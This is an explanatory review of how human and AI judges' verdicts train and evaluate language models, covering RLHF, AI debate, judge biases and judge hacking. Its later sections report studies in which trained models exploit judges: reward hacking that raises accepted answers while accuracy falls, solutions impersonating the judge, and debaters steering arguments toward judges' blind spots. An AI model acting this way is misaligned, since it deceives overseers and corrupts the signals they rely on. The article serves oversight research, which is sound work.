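# Modelling human judges for AI oversight: bias, belief change and heuristics in verdicts used to train and evaluate AI

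## Human verdicts as signals for training and evaluating AI

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, rely on people, called judges, to assess what the models produce. A judge reads two answers and marks the better one, or reads an argument between two AIs and decides which is right. The recorded choice or rating, with or without a stated confidence, is the verdict. Developers use verdicts in training, to make a model produce more of what judges favoured, and in evaluation, to score a finished model. Both uses treat verdicts as measurements of quality, but judges lean towards what they already believe and tend to like long answers. A judge model is an explicit account of how verdicts depend on the question, the arguments and the judge. Researchers build judge models to find out how far to trust a set of verdicts, and sometimes to correct them.

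### From a preference to a reward

The standard way to turn verdicts into a training signal is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks into four steps. First, paid judges, usually called annotators, rank several outputs of a model. Second, where more than one annotator ranked the same output, the developers combine the rankings, for instance by majority. Third, they fit a reward model, a second model that scores any output by how well it meets the criteria the annotators applied. Fourth, in the reinforcement learning step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, depend just as much on the verdicts but skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly.

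Most comparisons come down to A or B. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes rating scales with five or eight steps between "A is much better" and "B is much better", but even the eight-step answers end up as a plain win or loss before training. The reward model usually follows the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that a judge prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their scores $r_A$ and $r_B$:

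$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Training fits scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If 70% of judges prefer answer A to answer B, the best-fitting scores differ by ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, in A's favour. The gap is the same if A is wrong, because the formula depends only on which answer the judges chose. More verdicts from similar judges would only make the estimate more precise. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer is often just the better of the two, and both may be wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a labeller may reward confidence in a wrong answer.

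Evaluation can use the same kind of verdict without a reward model. Users of Arena, a public site, compare replies from two anonymous models, and chat products collect thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings on single replies.

Human verdicts are now only one source of signal. Developers can often check mathematics and code automatically, and for much else they use another model's verdicts. Lambert puts the cost of one human preference at a dollar or more and the cost of an AI's at under a cent. But he reports that leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that people still have to supply the reference answers in benchmarks. An AI that stands in for a human judge also has to be matched against human verdicts, which reintroduces human errors.

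### Debate and consultancy

Debate is a protocol in which two AIs argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. The arguments give the judge help that a single comparison does not. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, illustrate debate with a choice of holiday. One AI proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The first has no answer, so the judge picks Bali. The judge can decide by following the exchange, without knowing anything about passport services beforehand.

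In debate, the two debaters are trained on a zero-sum game, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The hope is that when both play as well as possible, the true and useful argument will win, but this depends on the judge.

In consultancy, one AI argues without an opponent for an answer that may be wrong, and the judge decides whether to accept it. Researchers mostly use consultancy as a baseline for debate, to see what the opponent adds.

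Experimenters run these protocols differently, in ways that matter for modelling the judge. Under the rules that Michael and colleagues (2023) gave their AI debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the judge decides when to end the debate and then assigns a probability to each answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) had judges record a true-or-false verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100 before the AIs said anything. Judges could question either debater during the three rounds that followed, and then gave a second verdict and confidence with a written reason. This design records judges' beliefs both before and after the debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) goes further and groups judges by their initial view of the topic. "Grounded" judges hold a true general view and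 "erroneous" judges a false one, before either group hears a debate on a narrower question within the topic.

### Kinds of error

Suppose someone asks an AI whether to run a laptop battery flat before charging it. The correct answer is no for the lithium-ion batteries in current laptops. The advice to drain batteries first dates from older nickel-cadmium cells. A judge must choose between a "yes" answer and a "no" answer. The experimenter knows which is correct (the ground truth) but doesn't tell the judge.

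Random error differs from verdict to verdict. A tired judge might misread a "not" and choose the wrong answer, but the next slip could just as easily favour the other side. With enough verdicts, such slips narrow the margin between the answers but rarely change which one comes out ahead.

Systematic error recurs in the same direction under the same conditions. Judges who learned about batteries when nickel-cadmium was common will pick "yes" today and again next week, and asking more such judges doesn't correct the error.

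A bias is a systematic shift in verdicts caused by something other than correctness. A judge who favours whichever battery answer is longer is biased. The older judges' error is also a bias, because it comes from a prior belief. A biased judge can still be right, for example when the longer answer is correct, so a simple count of correct verdicts may not reveal the bias.

A heuristic is a decision rule that uses only part of the available information. For example, a judge comparing answers to a question about a laptop might pick the one that cites the manufacturer and ignore everything else. This is often sensible when the judge has only thirty seconds, but it can mislead the judge when a model has learned to cite manufacturers whether or not its answers are correct.

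Belief updating is the change in the judge's probability for an answer after each turn of argument. The judge starts 70% sure of "yes", reads that the draining rule applied to an older kind of battery, and drops to 40%. Researchers often measure such changes in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. The argument moved the judge's log-odds from 0.85 to −0.41, a change of about −1.25.

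The distinction between random and systematic error matters more than the others because it determines whether more data will help. Suppose 101 judges vote independently, and each is right 60% of the time. Their majority is right about 98% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, because the question misleads most people, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Irving and Askell use Condorcet's jury theorem, which underlies this arithmetic, to make the point that voting improves weakly good judgment and worsens weakly bad judgment. The second case is the worrying one for AI oversight. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that human approval does not indicate correctness on fuzzy tasks that people find hard to supervise, such as much of safety research, so training on approval is not enough.

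### Two ways to model the same judge

A statistical model relates features of the case to verdicts and leaves the steps of thought out. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, provide a compact one. Each of their 369 participants read one AI-written debate about a detective story with a known culprit. In most of the debates one side's speeches used a device aimed at a particular weakness, such as extra length, or jargon that sounds expert and adds nothing. The basic model is a logistic regression:

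$$\text{log-odds}(\text{judge picks side A}) = \alpha + \beta X$$

X is +1 when side A has the device, −1 when side B has it and 0 when neither does. The constant α measures any general lean towards side A, and β measures the effect of the device. Liu and colleagues estimated that the devices moved verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. They kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six language models in a screening round, so the figure applies to arguments already selected for persuasiveness.

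A process model of the same judge describes the steps that lead to the verdict. In one version, the judge might form a first suspicion from the opening speeches, raise or lower it with each later argument, and name whichever suspect is ahead after the last turn. In another, the judge counts the reasons on each side and chooses the side with more.

The length manipulation shows why process models are useful. To make a side wordier, Liu and colleagues gave it an additional supporting reason. A positive β for length could then come from a judge who takes length as a sign of effort, one who counts reasons, or one who weighs the extra reason on its merits, which is hardly an error. The regression fits all three equally well. The process models make different predictions for a new debate in which one side adds words but no reasons. The added words should sway the judge who takes length as a sign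 of effort but not the judge who counts reasons.

Process models aren't better than regressions in general, because they need richer data and it is easy to write a plausible but false account of how judges think. If the only goal is to correct for length in debates much like those already collected, a regression may well be enough. The case for a process model gets stronger as new arguments become less like the ones in the existing data.

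### Where the proposal came from

Irving and Askell, then at OpenAI, made the early case for studying judges. They described debate as an amplifier. A judge who can follow good arguments and drop a bias once someone points it out will reach answers beyond their unaided ability, while a judge who enjoys hearing a prejudice confirmed will reward debaters for confirming it. They suspected that debate works only if judges are above some threshold of ability, but called this only an intuition and said they did not know whether people meet it.

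In one of their informal trials, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science before a lay judge, who picked the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert never corrected the misunderstanding because the expert could not tell what the judge was thinking. In a second debate, on a different question, judges could interrupt with questions, and all of them identified the honest side. The sample is tiny, but the honest expert in the first debate in effect lacked a model of the judge.

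In 2019, AI systems could not debate realistic questions in natural language, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments with people as both the debaters and the judge. AI systems can now debate such questions, and Rahman and colleagues and Liu and colleagues used AI debaters in their experiments. Irving and Askell's questions about the judge remain open: how well untrained people judge debates, whether skill in one subject carries over to another, and how to identify good judges without already knowing the answers.

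The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has since built a research programme on those questions. AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda starts with systematic human error and treats it as a problem of mechanism design, which means designing rules that produce good results even when participants are imperfect. Its suggestions include giving more weight to confident judges, letting judges confer, and testing whether extra time helps. In *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, including Irving, argue more broadly that human judgments enter at every stage of alignment training, from curating data to auditing the finished system, and that researchers have barely examined them. They name five bottlenecks, including biased and context-sensitive judgment and limited expertise for checking answers.

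Most of this work calls for experiments and better procedures, but Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues explicitly call for a model of the judge in *A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate*. They object to treating verdicts as if they came from a perfect oracle, and set out what data a realistic model would need.

### Working assumptions and the order of work

One of the two assumptions that judge modelling inherits from AISI's agenda is that an AI output has a quality knowable in principle, even if nobody can see it at the moment of judging. Without this assumption, "error" has no meaning. It suits the battery question but fits badly with a request for a poem. Coyne distinguishes verdicts that are evidence about a fact, and so can be mistaken, from verdicts that are closer to votes, where the judges have some authority to decide how a system should behave. A modeller who "corrects" the second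 kind is overruling people. Voudouris and colleagues list plural and contested values among their five bottlenecks, so the boundary between the two kinds is an unresolved problem for the programme itself.

The other assumption is that the model knows more than the judge about the task. This gap in knowledge makes judges fall back on tone, length and confidence, and also makes them hard to study. Experimenters can score verdicts only on questions they know the answers to, so they choose such questions and hide the answers from the judge. But the verdicts that matter most will be on questions whose answers no human knows.

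The first step in modelling a judge is therefore to decide whether the errors in a set of verdicts are large and systematic enough to need modelling. If they are, the next step is to collect data that show how judges decide, since verdicts alone are often consistent with more than one explanation. It makes sense to model the judge only after that, and to test the model on new judges and arguments. The last step is to use the model to correct verdicts or to change how people judge. The model then needs testing again, because AIs trained against a judge learn to exploit whatever errors remain, and the new tests should use the arguments those AIs produce.

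## Deciding whether verdicts can be used as they are

Building a judge model takes experiments on people, questions with known answers, and new tests each time the AI changes. Developers choosing between two drafts of a chatbot can often skip this work and count the judges' votes, because the judges' errors affect both drafts about equally. They usually can't skip it when they train a model for thousands of steps to please the same judges. The decision to use verdicts as they are depends on whether the errors are systematic, whether the AI controls what triggers them, whether the verdicts will be used to rank systems or to reward them in training, how strongly training optimizes for the verdicts, and whether anyone can check the answers.

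### The cost of one exploitable bias

A judge who picks the right side of a debate 65% of the time has log-odds of ln(0.65/0.35), or 0.62, of being right. If a presentation trick, such as padding a speech or filling it with jargon, adds 0.35 to the log-odds of whichever side uses it, the judge's accuracy depends on which side that is. Liu and colleagues measured an average shift of about this size. Their 8.6 percentage points convert to 0.35 for a judge who would otherwise be undecided.

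| Who uses the trick | Log-odds of picking the right side | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.62 | 65% |
| Only the wrong side | 0.27 | 57% |
| Only the wrong side, with a second trick of the same size | −0.08 | 48% |
| Both sides | 0.62 | 65% |
| One side, chosen by coin toss | 0.97 or 0.27 | 65% on average |

Two tricks make the judge right slightly less than half the time. Polling more judges then makes the majority verdict less accurate, and a majority of 101 independent judges would be right only about 34% of the time.

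When the trick is assigned to a side at random, accuracy barely changes, because the trick helps the right side as often as the wrong one. Accuracy falls when an AI can use the trick specifically to support wrong answers.

When both sides use the trick, the effects cancel if they add on the log-odds scale, but they may not add. If jargon adds 0.35 to the log-odds for a weak case but only 0.15 for a strong one, the judge ends up at 0.42, or 60%. Liu and colleagues gave one device to one side at a time, so we can't tell from their data whether the effects add, and they warn that biases may interact in less controlled debates. Some biases also help only one side. In the battery question, the outdated advice about nickel-cadmium cells supports only the "yes" answer, and an AI arguing "no" has no matching false belief to appeal to.

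### Whether the error is systematic

Suppose 20 judges each answer the same 100 questions, and 35% of their verdicts are wrong. If errors were random and equally likely on every question, a typical question would get about seven wrong verdicts, and only about one question in 20,000 would get 16 or more. Some questions are harder than others, but even if every judge were guessing, the chance of 16 or more wrong verdicts on a question would be only 0.6%. Several such questions in a set of 100 therefore mean that something is pulling the judges towards the wrong answer.

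A weaker version of this check needs no ground truth. The experimenter changes something irrelevant, such as the wording of a question, and sees whether verdicts shift together. AISI asks for similar experiments with human participants, because oversight protocols depend on results not changing drastically when the input changes slightly.

If the errors are random, collecting more verdicts will fix them. A majority vote will be right 95% of the time with about 27 independent judges who are each 65% accurate, or roughly 140 who are each 57% accurate. This can get expensive, but it doesn't require a model of how the judges think.

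### Whether the AI controls the trigger

In Liu and colleagues' debates, judges were right 63% of the time when the side defending the right answer spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. That is a serious bias, but no debater can exploit it if the experimenter decides who speaks first. Alternating the order spreads the effect evenly over right and wrong answers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes another solution, in which the debaters write each turn at the same time and see each other's text only afterwards.

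Length, jargon and a confident tone are different because the AI chooses them, though designers can limit some of that control. In the same experiment, debaters were told to keep each turn within 100 words and did not see the judges' prior beliefs. Hiding beliefs helps less than capping words, because an AI that has read a great deal of human writing can often guess what people believe about batteries.

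### Ranking systems and rewarding them

The same bias can be harmless in a ranking and ruinous in a reward. Suppose judges score an answer by its quality $q$ plus a bonus $\beta$ for every hundred words, where $x$ is the length in hundreds of words. When they compare answers A and B, the difference in score is

$$s_A - s_B = (q_A - q_B) + \beta\,(x_A - x_B)$$

If two systems write answers of about the same length, the last term disappears and the ranking is correct, however much the judges like long answers. If one system's answers are equally good but 200 words longer, and β is 0.35, that system wins 67% of comparisons. The ranking then needs correcting for length, which a simple statistical model may be able to do.

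Training pushes an AI towards answers with the highest score, and either $q$ or $x$ can raise that score. A hundred extra words raise it as much as a quality improvement that would lift a system's share of the votes against an equal rival from 50% to 59%, and padding is usually much easier to learn. Using answers of similar length in the original comparisons doesn't prevent this, because training can push the AI to lengths that nobody tested. A ranking also becomes a reward once developers select or tune models to climb it.

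### Why a low error rate may not be enough

A developer might accept systematic error if it is rare. AISI's own case for debate relies on a similar condition. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* requires, among other things, good human input for debate to reward the right behaviour. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) asks what "good" would have to mean.

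In its theoretical form, debate is a shortcut through a computation that is too long to run in full. The full computation typically breaks a hard question into a tree of smaller ones and puts the smallest to a human judge. Irving treats the judge as a noisy oracle, a function that takes a question and returns an answer drawn from a probability distribution:

$$H: X \to \Delta Y$$

Here $X$ is the set of questions, $Y$ the set of answers, and $\Delta Y$ the set of probability distributions over answers. The computation can average out the judge's random errors by repeating a question, but where the judge is systematically wrong, the computation has to reach its conclusion through other questions.

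Irving considers that a lot to demand, and proposes assuming instead that the judge doesn't err too often:

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}\,[\,H(x)\ \text{is wrong}\,] \le \varepsilon$$

The assumption is that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution $\mu$, though nobody has to know which ones. Irving wants an assumption that is sensible in advance, that experiments can verify, and that theorists can build protocols on. His protocol lets the debater attacking a claim overwrite up to a fraction ε of the judge's answers, so a claim is accepted only if it still holds despite that many errors.

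The problem is which distribution to use as $\mu$. It could be the natural distribution, meaning the questions people normally receive, or the induced distribution, meaning the questions that reach the judge once the AIs have learned to win. Irving calls the two "super different". Debaters could concentrate their questions on a strange set that makes up less than ε of the natural distribution, and the judge could be wrong about most of that set.

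Suppose a judge errs on 1% of the questions that laptop buyers usually ask, and all the errors concern battery care. Two AIs debate which of two laptops to buy. The AI defending the worse laptop gains little by arguing about screens or processors, where the judge is reliable. It does better by claiming that the other laptop's battery will degrade unless the owner drains it before every charge. If training teaches the debaters to settle half of all debates on that point, the judge can be wrong in half of them, even though the judge's beliefs are the same as before.

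If the error rate on natural questions is $\varepsilon$ and no question becomes more than $k$ times as common after training, the error rate after training can't exceed $k\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, a tenfold shift keeps errors to at most 10%, but a hundredfold shift leaves no guarantee. Nothing in debate training keeps $k$ small, and there are so many possible questions that $k$ could be enormous.

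According to Irving, one advantage of the induced distribution is that developers can observe it by looking at what the trained debaters ask, whereas they may not know the natural distribution. But they can do this only after training.

Judge hacking is winning verdicts by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. Voudouris, Witte and Akata use the term in the title of their June 2026 paper, *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*. Like Irving, Voudouris (2026) says in a seminar talk, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, that debaters can steer arguments towards the judge's blind spots. He proposes juries as a partial remedy, but they work only when the jurors don't share the blind spots.

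### What optimisation does to judges

The mildest form of optimisation is best-of-N selection, in which an AI writes N answers and the developer keeps the one the judge rates highest. Suppose the AI can't solve a certain problem, and one in twenty of its wrong answers would convince the judge. A single answer fools the judge 5% of the time, the best of ten does so 40% of the time, and the best of a hundred more than 99% of the time. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, found that choosing the best of ten was enough to produce judge hacking in some cases, without any training. They recommend best-of-N selection as a low-compute trial before a full training run.

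Reinforcement learning optimises answers for the judge's approval much more strongly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024), an early study with human judges, is cited in Wang's *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) as finding that reinforcement learning can make answers more convincing without making them more correct. Wang's own experiments measure how fast and how far this goes when the judge is an LLM.

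Wang trained two small language models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school maths problems. A frozen LLM judge, one that training never updates, read each problem and proposed solution and said whether the final answer was correct. The judge did not see the reference answer, and its score was the reward. The study covers 12 pairings of model and judge. For the smaller model, 150 steps of training against four of the judges had these effects on problems held back from training:

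| Judge | Answers the judge accepted, before and after | Answers that were correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |

Someone who saw only the verdicts would conclude that the model had improved under every judge. Many of the mistakes the judges missed were simple. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted one solution in which the model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

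To test whether the judges were the cause, Wang repeated the training with the true answers as the reward. The larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, so the judges had limited its improvement. The smaller model made no detectable gain, so its failure to improve with the judges is only weak evidence against them. However, the weakest judge does seem to have caused the smaller model's collapse.

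Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were fooled less by the end, with a rank correlation of −0.69 across the 12 pairings. A judge's size alone was a poor predictor of how badly it would be fooled. Two judges with 7 billion parameters started out accepting 16% and 27% of the smaller model's wrong answers, and ended up accepting 47% and 89%. Wang also tested whether the gap in ability between model and judge determines how fast hacking happens. Two comparisons chosen in advance went against that idea, but 12 pairings were too few to settle it.

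In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether an opponent helps, using much larger models. RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) is RLHF with an LLM judge in place of people. They trained a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style maths problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as a frozen judge. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution, the judge voted on it eight times, and the share of favourable votes was the reward. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic who argued that the solution was wrong, and the critic's reward was the share of votes against the solution.

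In the baseline, the solver learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Reward kept rising while accuracy fell. With the critic, the judge's verdicts tracked correctness for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

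That peak was 74.7%, a modest gain of about two percentage points over the baseline's 72.6%. A model trained on the true answers scored 77.3%. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on how long accuracy lasted, because a developer without ground truth can't tell when the peak has passed and so doesn't know when to stop.

Their results also give reasons to be cautious about debate. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking by default unless developers restrain the players. They report that Wells and colleagues, using a similar setup the same year, saw judge hacking get worse under debate even as accuracy rose. Hacking developed faster when the judge was shown two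 solutions side by side, the format of most human preference data, than when it was shown one.

*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a study of machine judges looking at images, supports the same conclusion. With a frozen judge, consultancy became less accurate as the AI grew more capable, while debate's accuracy held steady. But debate did only slightly better than combining the same judge's verdicts over random masks of the image. The opponent seems to have helped mostly by limiting reward hacking. When the experimenters trained the judges too, debate was about as effective as consultancy.

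Neither Wang nor Kenton and colleagues used human judges, so it is unclear how well their results carry over to people. A person would probably notice a maths solution that pretends to be its own examiner, but might miss a wrong sum at the end of a fluent solution, especially after reading many other answers that day. Liu and colleagues did use human judges, but they instructed their AIs to use the tricks. Their experiment therefore measures how vulnerable judges are, but doesn't show whether training would discover the same tricks. Only Wen and colleagues combined human judges with training, and they studied RLHF. None of these studies trained AIs to debate in front of human judges, which is the case that matters most for debate.

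### When nobody can check the answers

The maths experiments could detect judge hacking only because the experimenters had the correct answers. A developer who has correct answers to even a few hundred questions can do the same by keeping those answers out of training, running the latest model on the questions at intervals, and checking the judges' verdicts against them. If the judges accept more of the model's answers over time while fewer are correct, the verdicts no longer measure correctness.

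In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could decide what ε is. Irving wants experiments to verify the assumption about ε, but many of the questions that matter have no source of ground truth to compare the judge with.

Irving offered two answers. In some cases, a more expensive procedure, such as a team of experts with plenty of time, will give more accurate verdicts, and comparing the ordinary judge's verdicts with the team's helps estimate ε. This also requires knowing $\mu$, which he admitted is hard. Otherwise, developers could raise ε, the rate of errors that the protocol must tolerate, until it starts to prevent useful work, and then lower it a little. Irving said that this option "isn't amazing" but expected to need it for a number of safety settings.

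The first answer measures the judge's error rate, but only to within the expert team's own error rate. Suppose the judge and the team disagree on 8% of yes-or-no questions, and the team is wrong on 3%. Then the judge's error rate is between 5% and 11%. Without ground truth, though, the 3% is a guess, and a false belief that the judge and the experts share produces no disagreement. The second answer determines how much protection a developer is willing to put in place, not how often the judge is wrong, so the protection may be more or less than the judge's errors require. Wei Dai's objection therefore still holds for questions that even the best available experts get wrong.

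*Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that such questions are common in AI safety research. It distinguishes crisp tasks, where success is verifiable and experts agree, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria. Human verdicts on fuzzy tasks can still be reliable. People can recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to specify how, and the paper also lists writing as a fuzzy task on which human feedback is a reliable signal. The paper is concerned with fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, which it defines as those where human judgment is systematically flawed. Because the flaw is part of the definition, the claim to examine is that important tasks belong in this group.

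One of its examples is deciding how much a model's performance on an honesty test reveals about its behaviour elsewhere. Another is combining evidence that shares assumptions. If ten papers each suggest that a model is safe but all rely on the same theory of how models behave, they can all be wrong together, and a reviewer who treats them as independent will be far too confident. As evidence that experts make errors of this kind, the paper cites nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, despite a lack of supporting evidence. Later experiments and theory corrected them, but a developer who releases an AI after wrongly judging it safe may not get the chance to be corrected.

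Training on approval adds to the problem, since the errors that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers don't catch. The case is based on argument and historical examples rather than measured error rates for judges, so developers can't use it to predict how bad verdicts on a particular task will be. It is still a good reason not to assume that judges who do well on checkable tasks will do well on tasks that can't be checked.

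The paper suggests two ways to score verdicts when ground truth is missing. Researchers can have novices judge tasks that experts find easy to check and novices find hard. They can also use finished research projects whose results came out too late to be in the AI's training data. Both resemble the work that people would judge in real oversight, but people may not err in the same way on questions that no expert can answer.

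### Which combinations allow raw verdicts

| Judges' errors | What the AI can do | Use of the verdicts | Are raw verdicts good enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Anything | Ranking or reward | Yes, with enough verdicts on each item |
| Systematic | Nothing, because the experimenter sets the trigger, such as speaking order | Ranking or reward | Yes, once the experimenter balances the trigger |
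| Systematic | Controls the trigger, but nobody has trained or selected it on these verdicts | Ranking | Yes, if the systems are alike in the relevant feature; otherwise correct for it |
| Systematic | Controls the trigger, under best-of-N selection | Choosing outputs | Only if checks against ground truth on the selected outputs stay good |
| Systematic | Controls the trigger, under reinforcement learning, with ground truth for a sample | Reward | Only until the checks get worse; after that, a judge model or a new protocol |
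| Systematic | Controls the trigger, under reinforcement learning, with no ground truth | Reward | No, and a judge model is also hard to test |

To use the table, the developer has to know what triggers the error. A developer who has found an effect of speaking order and balanced the order may still have missed an effect of tone, and an AI under strong optimisation is quite likely to find it. For training, it's therefore safer to treat an unexplained systematic error as something the AI can control.

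Changing the situation is sometimes easier than modelling the judge. A word limit removes much of the AI's control over length, and a developer who stops at best-of-ten selection puts less optimisation pressure on the verdicts than one who trains for thousands of steps. These measures have drawbacks. Kenton and colleagues note that the word limit that kept their critic from exploiting length also stopped it from explaining subtle errors fully, even where a longer explanation might have helped the judge.

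## Collecting data that reveal how a judge decides

Suppose three judges finish a debate about whether to run a laptop battery flat before charging it. All three pick the correct answer, "no", and give it a probability of 60%. Before the debate, the first judge gave it 30%, the second 60% and the third 80%. In log-odds, the first moved 1.25 towards the truth, the second didn't move, and the third moved 0.98 away from it. A modeller who has only the verdicts can't tell the three judges apart.

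Final verdicts show how accurate judges are after a debate, but not how often they changed their answers. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 went from 64.2% correct before the debates to 71.1% after. They switched from a wrong answer to a right one in 15.5% of sessions, and from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6%.

### The data blueprint

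Liu and colleagues observe in their data blueprint that existing debate datasets cover the dialogue, the evidence or the outcome, but rarely all three for the same debate, and they offer a schema that links the three.

- **Dialogue:** the question, the participants and their roles, and a transcript in ordered paragraphs, each linked to its speaker and to a stage of the debate.
- **Evidence:** each item's source and the excerpt a debater used, with ratings of qualities such as credibility, relevance and how strongly it supports the claim.
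- **Verdict:** the judge's choice, together with the reasons in the judge's own words.

For debates between AIs, they advise saving the models and prompts, and giving debaters a fixed set of evidence instead of live web search. Michael and colleagues had already built a simple version of the evidence record for *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their debaters could write up to 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 characters of exact quotations from a source text. The software highlighted the quotations, which separated the evidence from the argument.

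The blueprint also matches five biases to the variables that might reveal them:

| Bias | Variables from the dialogue | Variables from the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring: giving too much weight to what comes first | Stage, turn number | Position in the speech, best time to use the item |
| Halo effect: letting a good impression of a source spread to its claims | Speaker, participant | Author's credibility, citation quality, technical complexity |
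| Confirmation bias: favouring what fits existing beliefs | Content, paragraph | Relevance, type of argument, resistance to counter-argument |
| Availability heuristic: judging by what comes easily to mind | Content | Type of evidence, density of jargon, scope of impact |
| Framing effect: reacting to how someone presents the facts | Content, paragraph | Type of argument, value in attack and defence, strength of support |

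For all five, the only variable from the verdict is the judge's written reason.

Liu and colleagues propose this analysis but don't carry it out, and they call the variables examples. Even so, the table's row for confirmation bias has no variable that measures what the judge believed beforehand, which the bias depends on. The schema also records the arguments at every turn but the judge only at the end, although the blueprint's reason for using ordered transcripts is that judges update their beliefs across turns.

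A complete record would still leave some questions open. If debaters usually put their best evidence first, a judge who weighs evidence correctly will look like one who favours whatever comes first. To tell the two apart, the experimenter has to move the same evidence to a different turn.

### Questions with hidden answers

A modeller who knows the correct answer can tell whether a judge is being pulled towards it or towards something else. Michael and colleagues kept the answer from judges by letting only the debaters read the full source, a science-fiction story. The judge saw the question, but only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. Because the stories were invented, judges could rarely guess the answer, and in 91% of debates their initial confidence in an answer was between 45% and 55%. This makes the effect of the arguments easier to measure, but leaves almost no prior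 belief to study.

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro and colleagues wanted judges with prior beliefs, so they chose scientific topics that people know only partly, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. They point out that topic choice involves a trade-off, since people hold their strongest beliefs on subjects like polarised politics, where there is often no agreed answer to score them against.

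Answer keys also contain mistakes. After each debate, Michael and colleagues asked the debaters, who had read the story, whether the official answer was correct. They estimated from the replies that a judge could agree with the key at most about 92.5% of the time. If a modeller counts every disagreement with the key as a judge's error, some of the measured "bias" will come from the question writers' mistakes.

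Judges can also get clues to the answer from sources other than the arguments. Michael and colleagues noticed that dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so they waited until both speeches were ready before showing either to the judge. Carro and colleagues told their online participants not to consult the internet or a chatbot, but that instruction is hard to enforce.

### Moving a feature from one side to the other

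Suppose the side defending the wrong answer always uses jargon, and judges are right 57% of the time. They might be poor at telling right from wrong and indifferent to jargon, or they might be better at it and swayed by jargon. Both explanations fit the earlier regression with one more term, $T$, which is +1 when side A is right and −1 when it is wrong:

$$\text{log-odds}(\text{judge picks A}) = \alpha + \gamma T + \beta X$$

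Here γ is how strongly judges favour the right answer. As before, $X$ marks the side with the device (in this case jargon), β is the device's effect, and α is any lean towards side A. If jargon is always on the wrong side, $X = -T$ and the model reduces to $\alpha + (\gamma - \beta)T$. The data then determine only the difference γ − β. Because γ and β are not separately identifiable, even unlimited data of this kind could not distinguish the two explanations.

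The remedy is counterbalancing, or giving the same feature to each side in turn. *Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate*, the blueprint's project page, asks whether the winner changes when the same advantage moves to the other side. Suppose judges are right 57% of the time when the wrong side uses jargon and 73% when the right side does. Leaving α aside, the log-odds are about 0.28 and 0.99. Half their sum gives γ, 0.64, and half their difference gives β, 0.36. A third set of debates, without jargon, can check whether jargon has the same effect for right and wrong sides. If it does, judges of those debates should be right about 65% of the time.

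Counterbalancing multiplies the number of debates. In their detective-story experiment, Liu and colleagues needed 68 debates for four stories, because each story had one plain version and 16 versions with a device (four devices, each used by either side in two wordings). To keep everything else constant, they rewrote only the speeches of the side using the device. This makes the comparison cleaner, but the opponent can't object to a device such as jargon. A live opponent might, so the measured effect could be larger than in a real debate.

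### Rotating the speaking order

Speaking order should also be varied within each question. In the detective-story experiment, the side accusing the real culprit spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. Liu and colleagues never reversed the order within a story, so the effect of order can't be separated from differences between the stories.

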